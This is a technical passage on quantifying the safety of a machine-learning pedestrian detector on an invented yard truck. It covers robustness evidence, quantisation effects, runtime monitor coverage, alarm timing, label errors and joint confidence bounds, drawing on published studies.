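Several assumptions are hard to defend for a truck's camera. The collected images have to represent the yard, but developers often balance their training data so that rare cases appear more often than in life. Every small pixel change within a cell also has to be equally likely, but rain or a low sun alters thousands of pixels in a pattern, and a slight turn of the camera shifts the whole picture, which can take the image far outside its cell. For images, the calculated uncertainty comes only from the choice of cells to sample and leaves out errors in the density map and in the failure rates within cells.

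The method also covers only how an object is labelled. Dong and colleagues leave the object's position, tracking and the timing of detection for later work, but a truck needs all three to brake in time. For the yard truck, the RAM is therefore better suited to comparing candidate detectors and finding weak spots than to replacing the count of 40 misses in 20,000 encounters.

### What a robustness result supports

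The failure chances within cells are an example of robustness evidence, meaning a proof or test that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. Such evidence does not show whether the output is correct. As Dong and colleagues point out, a classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust. Robustness evidence therefore supports a reliability claim only if the output is also correct.

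A proof covers every input within a stated distance of one image. If the label is correct, the network makes no mistakes in that neighbourhood. The proof does not show how often the camera will produce images from such neighbourhoods. A failed proof also does not mean that errors are likely. For one handwritten digit, Dong and colleagues estimated the chance of an error under random pixel changes at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, yet the verification tool AI2 could not prove that the neighbourhood was free of errors.

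Making a detector more robust can also make it less accurate. Dong and colleagues trained a small ground robot to detect five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its mean average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, from 0.99 to 0.80. For the one-way sign, the score fell to 0.52. They warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

The benefit of robustness is easy to count twice. Suppose an earlier version of the truck's detector missed 80 people in the same 20,000 encounters. The makers retrain it on noisy and blurred images, and the misses fall to 40. A separate robustness test then shows that the new version withstands half of the disturbances that defeated the old one. Multiplying the new miss rate of 0.0020 by one half to reflect this result, giving 0.0010, would count the benefit twice, because the fall to 40 misses already includes it.

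That would be wrong, because the 40 already excludes the people whom the retraining saved. The mistake could also lead the makers to accept a weaker monitor, because with a failure probability of 0.0010, the monitor and lidar channel would appear to need a combined coverage of only 92% instead of 96%.

Dong and colleagues sum up their approach with the slogan that reliability equals "generalisability × robustness". Readers who take this literally could make the same error. The actual calculation uses robustness only once, in the probability of failure in each cell. They describe the method as adding test cases around each original example, which improves the measurement of the failure probability but doesn't justify discounting it.

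Robustness tests do add information when they cover conditions that the encounters left out. Suppose the lens was clean throughout the 20,000 encounters but will be dirty on one demand in ten, and the detector misses 1% of people through a dirty lens. The estimated failure probability then rises from 0.0020 to 0.9 × 0.0020 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0028.

### Testing the version that runs on the truck

All of this evidence must be about the network that will run on the truck, which is rarely the one the developers trained. Engineers usually compress a network to fit it onto an edge device. The most common method is quantisation, which stores the network's numbers with fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

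Even without compression, a change of hardware can alter the output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In single precision the result is 0, because the format cannot store the added 1. In double precision it is 1. The order of operations can also change the result, and different chips and software libraries use different orders.

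Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to build networks that behave well in theory but badly on a particular device. Every verification tool they tested missed the bad behaviour, because these tools analyse the ideal network rather than the installed one. An honest developer would not build such a network, and the differences are usually small in ordinary networks, but a proof about the ideal network still does not automatically hold for the installed one. Fixed-point arithmetic has a known limit on rounding error, so it may make it possible to prove properties of the installed network.

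Recent measurements of how quantisation affects robustness give mixed results. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested 26 networks that count people in images, using 23 kinds of disturbance such as haze, blur and sensor noise. It measured how much the disturbances increased each network's counting error, as a percentage of its error on clean images. Going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers typically changed this percentage by 0.04 points. Going to 8-bit integers typically changed it by 1.91 points, and by around 6 points for distant defocus and for noise. The disturbances did less harm after 8-bit quantisation in 60 comparisons and more harm in 44, a split that could easily be chance.

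On two of the four datasets, 8-bit quantisation changed which network had the lowest error under disturbance. A team that chose its detector at full precision and compressed it afterwards could therefore end up with the wrong one. Hasan and Peng also examined four networks that mark each person's position. At full precision, disturbances mostly made these networks miss people and seldom made them mark people who were not there. Missing people is the more dangerous error for a truck that must stop for them.

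Object detectors are closer to the truck's case. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) tested five sizes of the YOLO12 detector. Converting the smallest to 8-bit integers lowered its average precision on clean images from 0.405 to 0.333. Light noise lowered the original's score by 24.5%, to about 0.31, and the quantised version's by 29.4%, to about 0.23. Under blur, the quantised versions mostly lost no larger a share of their scores than the originals. Karimov and colleagues also tried using a mixture of clean and degraded images to set the number ranges for quantisation, which helped the largest detector against noise but did not consistently help the others.

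Testing a model only on clean images can be badly misleading when its weights are stored in fewer bits. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) reduced the weights of the image classifier DeiT-small to 4 bits. Its accuracy on clean images fell only from 79.9% to 78.9%, but its accuracy on images with severely reduced contrast fell from 39.5% to 33.8%.

ResNet-50, a second network in the same experiments, lost almost nothing under the disturbances reported for it. But it shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, while DeiT-small shrank from 84 to 26, so most of ResNet-50 apparently stayed at its original precision. The result is therefore poor evidence that similar networks tolerate 4-bit weights.

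Compressed networks can be more robust than the originals. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) applied 15 compression recipes to three networks. On each of two sets of disturbed images, 69% of the compressed versions did at least as well as the originals, but in the worst case the error under disturbance doubled. Many of the recipes include further training, which may explain part of the improvement, since some compressed networks also became more accurate on clean images. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites earlier work in which 8-bit networks on edge hardware resisted some deliberate attacks better than their full-precision counterparts.

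These results vary too much for a standard correction to convert the original network's failure rate into the compressed network's, so the makers have to measure the compressed network. Most of these studies cannot replace that measurement, even for a similar network, because their accuracy tests did not run on edge hardware. Karimov and colleagues used a desktop graphics card. Hasan and Peng measured accuracy on a server and used an edge computer only to measure speed and energy.

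Speed also needs testing, because a correct detection that comes too late counts as a miss. Engineers often quantise a network to make it faster, but in Hasan and Peng's tests on an edge computer, the 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one in 17 of 104 comparisons.

The truck's 40 misses in 20,000 therefore count as evidence only if they come from the quantised detector on the truck's own computer, with the final software and at the full camera rate. The makers can replay recorded encounters through that computer, which is much cheaper than staging them again. Running the original network on the same recordings shows which people only the quantised version misses. Two versions with 40 misses each could miss different people, and the monitor may catch one set of misses well and the other poorly.

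## Measuring how much a monitor reduces the hazard

The yard truck's detector missed 40 people in 20,000 encounters. A monitor makes the truck safer only if it raises an alarm during such a miss, early enough for the truck to avoid the person. Many published scores measure other abilities, usually how well a monitor recognises unusual images, so they cannot be used as the coverage value in the truck's fault tree.

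### Three types of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by the problem that each one targets.

| Type of monitor | What it checks | What it can catch | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational design domain | Operating conditions, against fixed limits | Use in conditions that the system was not designed for | Errors under permitted conditions |
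| Out-of-distribution | The input, against the training data | Permitted but unfamiliar inputs | Errors on familiar-looking inputs |
| Out-of-model-scope | The network's internal values or outputs | Signs that this particular network is failing | Errors that leave no such sign |

On the truck, a design-domain monitor could compare a rain gauge's reading with the permitted limit. An out-of-distribution monitor could check whether the picture is brighter than almost all the training images. A model-scope monitor could check for people detected in one frame but not the next.

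Design-domain monitors mostly apply fixed rules, which engineers can verify with conventional methods. An out-of-distribution monitor is not based on what the network can do, so it also rejects unfamiliar images that the network would have handled correctly. A model-scope monitor is specific to one network, because another network would fail on different inputs.

Papers use these terms differently. Much of the literature calls a monitor "out-of-distribution" if it compares a network's internal representation of an image with familiar ones. Dario and colleagues call it a model-scope monitor, because an odd representation may be caused by the network rather than the image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" more narrowly, for inputs whose internal representation lacks the features that the network's prediction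 relies on.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures that apply to all of these types. If a monitor accepts or rejects each output separately, then on n test inputs:

safety gain = wrong outputs rejected ÷ n

residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted ÷ n

availability cost = correct outputs rejected ÷ n

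Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the error rate without the monitor. Coverage is the safety gain divided by that sum.

In the invented example, the truck's monitor flags 28 of the 40 misses in time. Its safety gain is 28 ÷ 20,000 = 0.0014, its residual hazard is 12 ÷ 20,000 = 0.0006, and its coverage is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70.

The general definitions compare the behaviour of the whole system, using scores for safety and for progress with its task:

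safety gain = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

residual hazard = average of (safety with a perfect component − safety with the monitor)

availability cost = average of (task progress without the monitor − task progress with it)

This version can also give a negative safety gain, when a monitor's alarms do more harm than good.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues applied the simpler measures to a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used LARD, a public dataset with 12,212 synthetic training images, and kept the 7,868 (about 64%) that fell within the operational design domain. They trained a small YOLOv5 detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, including some images from outside the design domain.

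An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely. The detector found 78% of the runways, and 87% of its boxes were correct. It made an error on 20.2% of the images.

The three monitors worked in sequence:

- The design-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of a normal approach. It did not check the weather, which the dataset does not record.
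- The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-scope monitor examined values from the network's last layer before the output. It rejected detections whose values fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

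| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Design domain + out-of-distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| Design domain + model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
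| Out-of-distribution + model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

The last column gives the safety gain to expect from rejecting, at random, the same number of images as each combination rejected. It is the share of images rejected (safety gain plus availability cost) multiplied by the error rate of 0.202. This column is not a result from Dario and colleagues.

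The design-domain and out-of-distribution monitors together cut the hazard by more than a third, from 0.202 to 0.127, with an availability loss of 0.275. The design-domain and model-scope monitors together reached the same residual hazard with a smaller availability loss of 0.203.

The first pair did only slightly better than random rejection. It rejected 35% of the images and had a safety gain of 0.074, while rejecting the same number at random would have given 0.070. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from using the detector less often, and the detector was still wrong on 19.5% of the images that the pair accepted. The model-scope monitor was more selective, with almost twice the gain of random rejection.

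The design-domain monitor is still useful. The makers have evidence only for the conditions they tested, so they need some way to keep the system within those conditions, even if the detector works almost as well outside them. The out-of-distribution monitor was also deliberately simple.

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors but also rejected 39% of the images the detector had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that this leaves too little availability for a safety-critical system.

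### What happened with corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images with extra brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. They tested only the out-of-distribution and model-scope monitors, because the corruptions did not change the flight data that the design-domain monitor uses.

The out-of-distribution monitor rejected almost every noisy image, however light the noise. It therefore caught all the errors, but under the lightest noise the detector was still right on 68% of the images. Under medium fog, the monitor caught 76% of the errors and rejected 79% of the correctly handled images. Dario and colleagues accept these unnecessary rejections because such corruptions are rare in practice. That may be reasonable for a truck in a yard with two foggy days a year, but not for one in a yard with fifty.

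The same monitor did badly on the blur that imitates frosted glass. At medium blur strength, the monitor caught 16% of the errors while rejecting 19% of all images, so rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught slightly more errors.

The model-scope monitor performed poorly under noise. At the highest noise level, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors. This is probably because the monitor examines the values behind each predicted box, so it has nothing to examine when the detector finds no runway.

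This matters for the truck because its dangerous error is a missing detection. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) makes the same point about monitors that rely on a detector's confidence scores. The monitor it proposes avoids the problem by summarising the network's internal activity over the whole scene.

### Why a good out-of-distribution score is not coverage

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss some of a network's errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a detector that rejected every unusual image and accepted every ordinary one. They tested it on 27 sets of unusual images, with two networks each. When the unusual images showed new kinds of object, the median share of errors it caught was below 93%. The median was lower still for changed conditions, such as blur, and for deliberately manipulated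 images. The errors it missed were on ordinary images.

The share of errors a monitor catches also depends on how many images are unfamiliar. Suppose a network gets every unfamiliar image wrong, and 6% of the familiar ones. If half of all images are unfamiliar, a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1 image in 100 is unfamiliar, it catches about 14%, because most errors occur on familiar images. Benchmarks usually contain many unfamiliar images, so they can make such a monitor look far more useful than it would be in an ordinary yard.

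Real detectors make mistakes because a network learns only the features that its training task requires. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal representations of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats. A standard distance-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one.

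Using the network's confidence instead does not solve this. According to *CORE* (2026), confidence-based methods cannot detect unfamiliar images that the network answers confidently. Li and colleagues add that a network can be unsure about a familiar image because the image is ambiguous.

AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, but a working monitor uses only one, so AUROC would not be a coverage figure even if it measured the right errors. Yatbaz and colleagues show how much the threshold matters. They monitored a lidar-based detector on recorded drives and counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in the area ahead. Their best monitor had an AUROC of 0.704.

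| Share of error frames caught | Share of good frames with a false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

A truck maker could therefore advertise 95% coverage per frame with this monitor, but the truck would spend most of its time responding to false alarms.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

Coverage of unknown conditions is particularly hard to measure. Kläs and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many inputs outside a component's intended scope, so nobody can test a representative sample. The makers can use ordinary yard recordings to measure how often a monitor raises false alarms, but to measure how often it detects unknown conditions, they would need a fair sample of situations they have not thought of.

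They can still report results for the unusual images they have, but the results depend heavily on which images those are. In the runway experiment, the out-of-distribution monitor caught from 16% to 100% of the errors, depending on the corruption. An average over the fifteen versions would mostly reflect which corruptions Dario and colleagues chose. Known limits are easier to assess, because the makers can drive the truck across the yard boundary many times and count how often its position monitor reacts.

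Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review the field from a safety engineer's point of view. They recommend setting measurable requirements at the specification stage, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". They also warn against assuming that unfamiliar inputs are unsafe and familiar ones are safe. They consider a low rate of missed detections more important than a high AUROC, although too many false alarms also cause problems.

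Hodge and colleagues also want detectors to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the task. For example, a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should still work under a black one. They add that few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the worst-case time, which a safety argument needs.

This is sensible advice, but for the fault tree, the truck's makers should state their requirement in terms of missed people rather than unfamiliar images.

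### An alarm has to leave time to act

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) tested two warning systems on a simulated small car in crossing traffic. One measured how hard the car's planning software was working to keep its distance from other vehicles, and the other combined 15 checks based mainly on predicted distances. An alarm counted as useful only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could prevent a collision.

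At least one system gave a useful warning in 231 (75%) of the 309 collisions that braking could have prevented. Counting alarms regardless of timing would raise coverage to 100%, because an alarm also sounded in each of the other 78 collisions. The earliest alarm in those 78 came a median of 0.05 seconds after the last moment for braking.

Chahine and colleagues also reran the 85 collisions for which only the planning-based system had warned in time, with the car braking fully at the alarm. The car avoided 82 of them, so a timely alarm did not always prevent the collision.

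Designers often make alarms more reliable by requiring a detection in several consecutive frames. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of pedestrian and cyclist safety, requires three in a row for this reason. At ten frames a second, the two extra frames take 0.2 seconds, in which a truck moving at 5 metres per second travels a metre. If a person has to respond to the alarm, their reaction time adds to the delay. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) uses reaction times of 0.84 seconds for an attentive pedestrian and 1.87 seconds for a distracted one.

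The most reliable test is to run the same scenarios with and without the monitor. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes this approach. Guerin and colleagues did this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. They ran 53 simulations with image faults such as rain and sun flare. The monitor stopped the car when contrast was low or when detections changed implausibly between frames.

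Frame by frame, the monitor caught 76% of the detector's errors at an availability cost of 0.065. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. The simulation exaggerated this loss because the car never restarted after an alarm. It also let the car stop instantly, which made the monitor look more effective. Only about eight runs (15%) would have ended in an accident without the monitor, so the estimate that it prevented half of them is based on very few cases.

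### When alarms cause harm

An unnecessary alarm can be dangerous if the fallback is worse than carrying on. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor for drones that choose an emergency landing site from camera images. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor rejected 80% of the unsafe candidate sites, but the safety score of the final landing place rose by only 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1. In some cases the monitor made the landing more dangerous by rejecting a good site when there was no other.

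The truck's response is milder, since it only slows down, though this still carries some of the rear-end risk of a false stop.

Hodge and colleagues warn that too many alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it. Suppose the truck's monitor raises an alarm in 5% of the 19,960 encounters the detector handled correctly (another invented figure). That makes 998 false alarms, or about 36 for every useful one, before counting any that occur when nobody is near. A yard manager whose truck keeps slowing down for no visible reason may well switch the monitor off. If it is off for one shift in four, and the detector misses people equally often on every shift, coverage falls from 0.70 to about 0.53. The makers should therefore set a limit on false alarms per hour and test the monitor at the threshold the yard will use.

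### How certain is the truck's 0.70?

The 20,000 encounters include only 40 misses, and only those misses provide information about coverage. The binomial method used for the detector's upper bound gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.56 on coverage, well below the measured 0.70.

With ten times as many misses and the same proportion flagged, the bound would rise to about 0.66, but the makers would need about 200,000 encounters to collect that many misses. A better detector would take even longer because it misses less often. The makers could produce misses faster by dirtying the lens or dimming the lights, but they would then be measuring coverage under those conditions, which may differ from coverage in ordinary use.

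For the bound to hold, the makers must also fix the alarm threshold before looking at the 40 misses, as Chahine and colleagues did by setting theirs on separate scenarios. Otherwise, they could lower the threshold until the monitor flagged enough of them. As with the detector's bound, the misses must be independent of one another.

If four of the 28 alarms had come too late for slowing to help, coverage would be 24 ÷ 40 = 0.60, with a lower bound of about 0.46. The coverage figure applies only to this version of the detector, since a retrained one may miss different people.

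The monitor leaves a residual hazard of 6 in 10,000 demands, while the trial division of the safety target allows only 8 in 100,000 for detector failures that get past both the monitor and the lidar channel. The lidar channel must therefore catch at least 87% of the misses the monitor lets through. If the makers use the upper bound of 0.0026 for the detector's failure probability and the lower bound of 0.56 for the monitor's coverage, the lidar channel must catch 93%.

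## Combining test results, monitoring and out-of-scope use in one equation

The yard truck's figures so far are based on the assumptions that every demand falls within its operational design domain and that annotators marked every person in the test recordings. Kläs and colleagues drop both assumptions and build, term by term, an upper bound on the probability that a learned component makes a dangerous error without giving a warning. Their example is the stop-sign detector, for which this probability must be below 0.002 with 99.99% confidence.

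### Failures within the scope

Suppose first that the car never leaves its intended conditions, public roads in Germany, and that the test labels are correct. Then the only quantity that matters is f, the probability that the detector misses a stop sign on those roads. Kläs and colleagues imagine testing the detector on 100,000 images that each contain a stop sign. Images without one are unnecessary because only a missed sign is dangerous.

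The 99.99% upper bound on f must not exceed 0.002, which allows fewer than 149 misses. A detector whose true miss rate is 1 in 500 would miss 200 signs on average, and would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing fewer than 149.

### Use outside the scope

The car may cross into France, the authorities may redesign the sign, or new kinds of buildings and road users may change what street scenes look like. Let q be the probability that a demand falls outside the scope. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside it, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails there:

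P(unsafe) ≤ f × (1 − q) + q

With the illustrative q of 0.0005, the highest acceptable value of f is (0.002 − 0.0005) ÷ (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. Situations that no test covers account for a quarter of the 0.002 allowance.

Deciding which failures belong in q takes some care. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a detector built for European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside its scope, but a rare European sign is within scope even if it hardly appears in the training images, so missing it counts towards f. They also list less obvious ways operating data can drift from the training data, such as a worn sensor mounting that vibrates, or a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit.

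Kläs and colleagues let q grow over time and estimate it from the fleet's past locations, its recorded images and the rate at which traffic signs have changed. The safety claim therefore holds only for a limited time. Once q reaches 0.002, even a detector that never missed a sign on German roads would fail the target, unless something detects that the car has left its scope.

### Detecting failures

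A miss is not unsafe if a monitor flags it and the rest of the system responds in time. If c is the monitor's coverage within the scope, only a share 1 − c of the misses remains:

P(unsafe) ≤ f × (1 − q) × (1 − c) + q

In the example, about 200 test images produce misses, and the monitor detects 85 of them. The measured coverage is 0.425, but with only 200 cases the lower bound at 99.99% confidence is about 0.30. With that bound, the limit on f rises to 0.0015 ÷ (0.9995 × 0.70), or about 0.0021.

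The equation that Kläs and colleagues print is slightly different:

P(unsafe) ≤ f × (1 − q − c) + q

The printed bound subtracts f × c for the detected failures, but only f × (1 − q) × c of them occur within the scope. The bound is therefore too low by f × q × c, which here is 0.0021 × 0.0005 × 0.30, or about 3 in 10 million. This does not change any of the rounded figures in the example.

The slip would matter for a very good monitor. With coverage of 0.99 and 1% of demands outside the scope, 1 − q − c is zero, so the printed formula would give no risk from missed signs in Germany however bad the detector was. Higher coverage would make the term negative. Kläs and colleagues rule out negative values by requiring that c not exceed 1 − q. The exact form needs no such condition, so there is no reason to use the printed one.

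### Detecting out-of-scope use

If the system notices a share g of the demands outside its scope, the last term shrinks:

P(unsafe) ≤ f × (1 − q) × (1 − c) + q × (1 − g)

A GPS receiver can detect that the car is in France. Kläs and colleagues suppose that driving abroad makes up half of all out-of-scope use and that the receiver detects 99% of it. They count no other out-of-scope use as detected, so g is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The limit on f becomes about 0.0025.

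| Terms in the equation | Highest allowed bound on f | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures within the scope | 0.0020 | 148 |
| + use outside the scope | 0.0015 | about 105 |
| + detection of failures | 0.0021 | about 160 |
| + detection of out-of-scope use | 0.0025 | about 190 |

Only the first number in the last column comes from Kläs and colleagues. The others come from applying the same binomial method with the bound on coverage kept at 0.30.

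The GPS check is what Dario and colleagues call a design-domain monitor, so engineers can test it directly. Kläs and colleagues also recommend more advanced out-of-distribution detectors, but only as a last line of defence. They leave these detectors out of g because developers cannot measure how much out-of-scope use they would detect.

Later work supports this caution. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that the error rates of several leading detectors, and even their ranking, change when developers tune them on a different set of unusual images. Li and colleagues found that detectors relying on a classifier's confidence or internal features have a basic weakness that larger models, more training data and training on unusual images do not remove. A value of g taken from a benchmark would therefore be weak evidence of its value on a particular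 road or yard.

### Labelling errors

The reliability of test results depends on the test data. In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) give three requirements for this data: the developers did not use it to build the component, it represents the intended scope, and its labels are correct. Kläs and colleagues quantify only the last requirement.

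Suppose an annotator overlooks a stop sign and labels the image as having none. If the detector also misses the sign, the test records a correct answer. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure. The true failure rate is then at most the recorded rate plus w, the probability of a wrong label. They don't assume the detector does equally well on wrongly labelled images, because images that confuse people are often hard for the detector too.

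With w = 0.001, the simplest version of the test allows fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. The later limits on f also fall by 0.001, to 0.0005, 0.0011 and 0.0015.

The last two of these figures are too generous. They let the monitor catch 30% of the hidden failures as well, although nobody has measured its coverage on them. A poster on the same model corrects this. In Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, the label term gets no credit for detection. Combined with the exact detection term, this gives:

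P(unsafe) ≤ (1 − q) × [f × (1 − c) + w] + q × (1 − g)

The limits on f with failure detection, and then with out-of-scope detection as well, become about 0.0007 and 0.0011.

In the equation, w is the share of real stop signs that the labels omit, which can be much larger than the label error rate over all images. If 1 road image in 100 shows a stop sign and 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, the wrong labels could omit up to a tenth of all the stop signs.

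Published datasets suggest that 0.001 is optimistic. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate four widely used detection datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. Their strict count of missing labels included only objects at least 40 pixels high that the annotators classified with at least 80% agreement. For every 100 objects in the original labels, they found another 2.4 in both KITTI and Pascal VOC, 3.6 in Cityscapes and 7.3 in COCO. With w at 0.024, the bound would be at least twelve times the stop-sign target even if the detector passed every test.

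Pedestrians are closer to the truck's task. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*) re-annotated 1,497 KITTI street images and found 42 clearly visible pedestrians that the original labels had missed, equal to 4.7% of the 896 labelled ones. This count already excludes small figures, doubtful cases and regions that the dataset marks as unlabelled. A check of the new labels suggested that they still missed about 0.5% of pedestrians, five times the rate that Kläs and colleagues assume.

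Software can help to find missing labels, but the tools in the 2025 study start from objects that a detector has found and the labels lack. They therefore never flag a person whom both the annotator and the detector missed, and w is meant to cover those people. On the study's usual criteria, the detectors behind these tools failed to find up to 44% of the missing or badly placed labels. The cheapest way of correcting labels introduced more errors than it removed.

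A better approach is to have annotators relabel a random sample from scratch, then check how many of the people missing from the original labels the detector finds. If it finds nine out of ten, the makers can reduce w to a tenth of the label error rate, with a confidence bound that accounts for the sample size. For labels as incomplete as KITTI's, w would still be 0.0047, more than twice the stop-sign target.

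### Several bounds at once

The bounds on f and c each hold with 99.99% confidence, so each has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The result relies on both, and may fail if either is wrong. The union bound limits the combined chance of error: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. For bounds with error probabilities α₁ to αₖ:

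joint confidence ≥ 1 − (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ)

For f and c together, this guarantees 99.98% rather than 99.99%. If all five inputs were bounds at 99.99%, the guarantee would be 99.95%. The rule holds even when the errors are related, which they may well be here because both bounds come from the same test images.

To keep the joint level at 99.99%, the makers can calculate each of the two bounds at 99.995%. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to an emergency-braking system, sorting test data into bins by distance to the obstacle and dividing the permitted chance of error equally among the bins. With 20 bins and a joint level of 95%, each bin would need an interval at 99.75%. Narrower bins describe the detector more precisely, but each contains less data, so the intervals widen. *Interval POMDP Shielding for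 Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) also uses this rule, for a shield. The shield blocks any action it cannot show to be safe enough for every set of perception error rates within the intervals.

A joint confidence level accounts only for sampling error. In a simulation by Cleaveland and colleagues, the detection probability also varied with distance within each bin. Unless they widened the intervals to account for this variation, the calculated range contained the system's true safety only when the bins were very small.

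At such high confidence, splitting the error probability raises the upper bounds only slightly. With 200 misses in 100,000 images, the upper bound on f rises from 0.00258 to 0.00261. Combining two pessimistic values adds more pessimism than the split does, because the result assumes that both measurements erred by chance in the dangerous direction.

*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives an extreme case. A system works only if both of its components work. One component has passed all 6 of its tests and the other all 8. Multiplying two separate 95% lower bounds gives a system reliability of at least 0.417 with 90% joint confidence. Li instead ranks all the possible test results from worst to best, then finds the lowest system reliability at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have more than a 10% chance. This raises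 the lower bound to 0.681 from the same 14 tests.

The joint method requires a search over all combinations of component reliabilities, and a search that stops early overstates the system's reliability. In Li's example, it could stop at 0.85 for each component and report a lower limit of 0.7225. The procedure would then be right at most 88.7% of the time for some systems, instead of the intended 90%. Li's algorithm avoids this by reporting only a value proved to be no higher than the correct limit.

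If a detector and its monitor ran in the same test, the makers can more simply count the undetected misses directly. In the stop-sign example, the monitor detected 85 of the 200 misses, leaving 115 undetected in 100,000, with a 99.99% upper bound of about 0.0016. Multiplying the separate bounds for the detector and monitor gives a higher figure, 0.00258 × 0.70, or about 0.0018.

That difference decides whether the total meets the target of 0.002. Including 0.00025 for undetected out-of-scope use, the total is about 0.00206 with the separate bounds and about 0.00185 with the direct count. A wrong-label rate of 0.001 would push either total well over the target.

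### The truck's combined figure

The same choice arises for the truck. Its detector's 95% upper bound is 0.0026, and its monitor's 95% lower bound of 0.56 leaves a share of 0.44 uncovered. Multiplying 0.0026 by 0.44 gives about 0.0011, which holds with 90% confidence by the union bound. For 95% confidence, the makers would have to calculate each bound at 97.5%, which raises the product to about 0.0013.

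Counting the 12 unflagged misses in 20,000 encounters directly gives an upper bound of about 0.00097 with 95% confidence. This bound is lower and more certain, so the makers should use it. They would need separate bounds only if the evidence came from separate tests, such as trying the monitor on hundreds of extra misses from other recordings.

The makers also estimate that 1 demand in 1,000 falls outside the operational design domain, and that the truck detects 80% of these in time to stop or slow down safely. (Both figures are invented.) If the labels are complete, the total is:

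0.999 × 0.00097 + 0.001 × (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.0012

The 95% confidence applies only to the count of unflagged misses. If the makers are also 95% sure that q is at most 0.001 and 95% sure that g is at least 0.80, the union bound gives 85% confidence in the total. A strict statistician would object to adding a statistical error rate to degrees of belief, but leaving out the doubt about q and g would be worse.

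### Measured inputs and expert judgement

The makers measure the unflagged misses directly, and they can also measure w if they pay for the re-annotation. Staged crossings help because the makers know when they sent a dummy across, whereas they depend on annotators to label recordings pooled from other yards.

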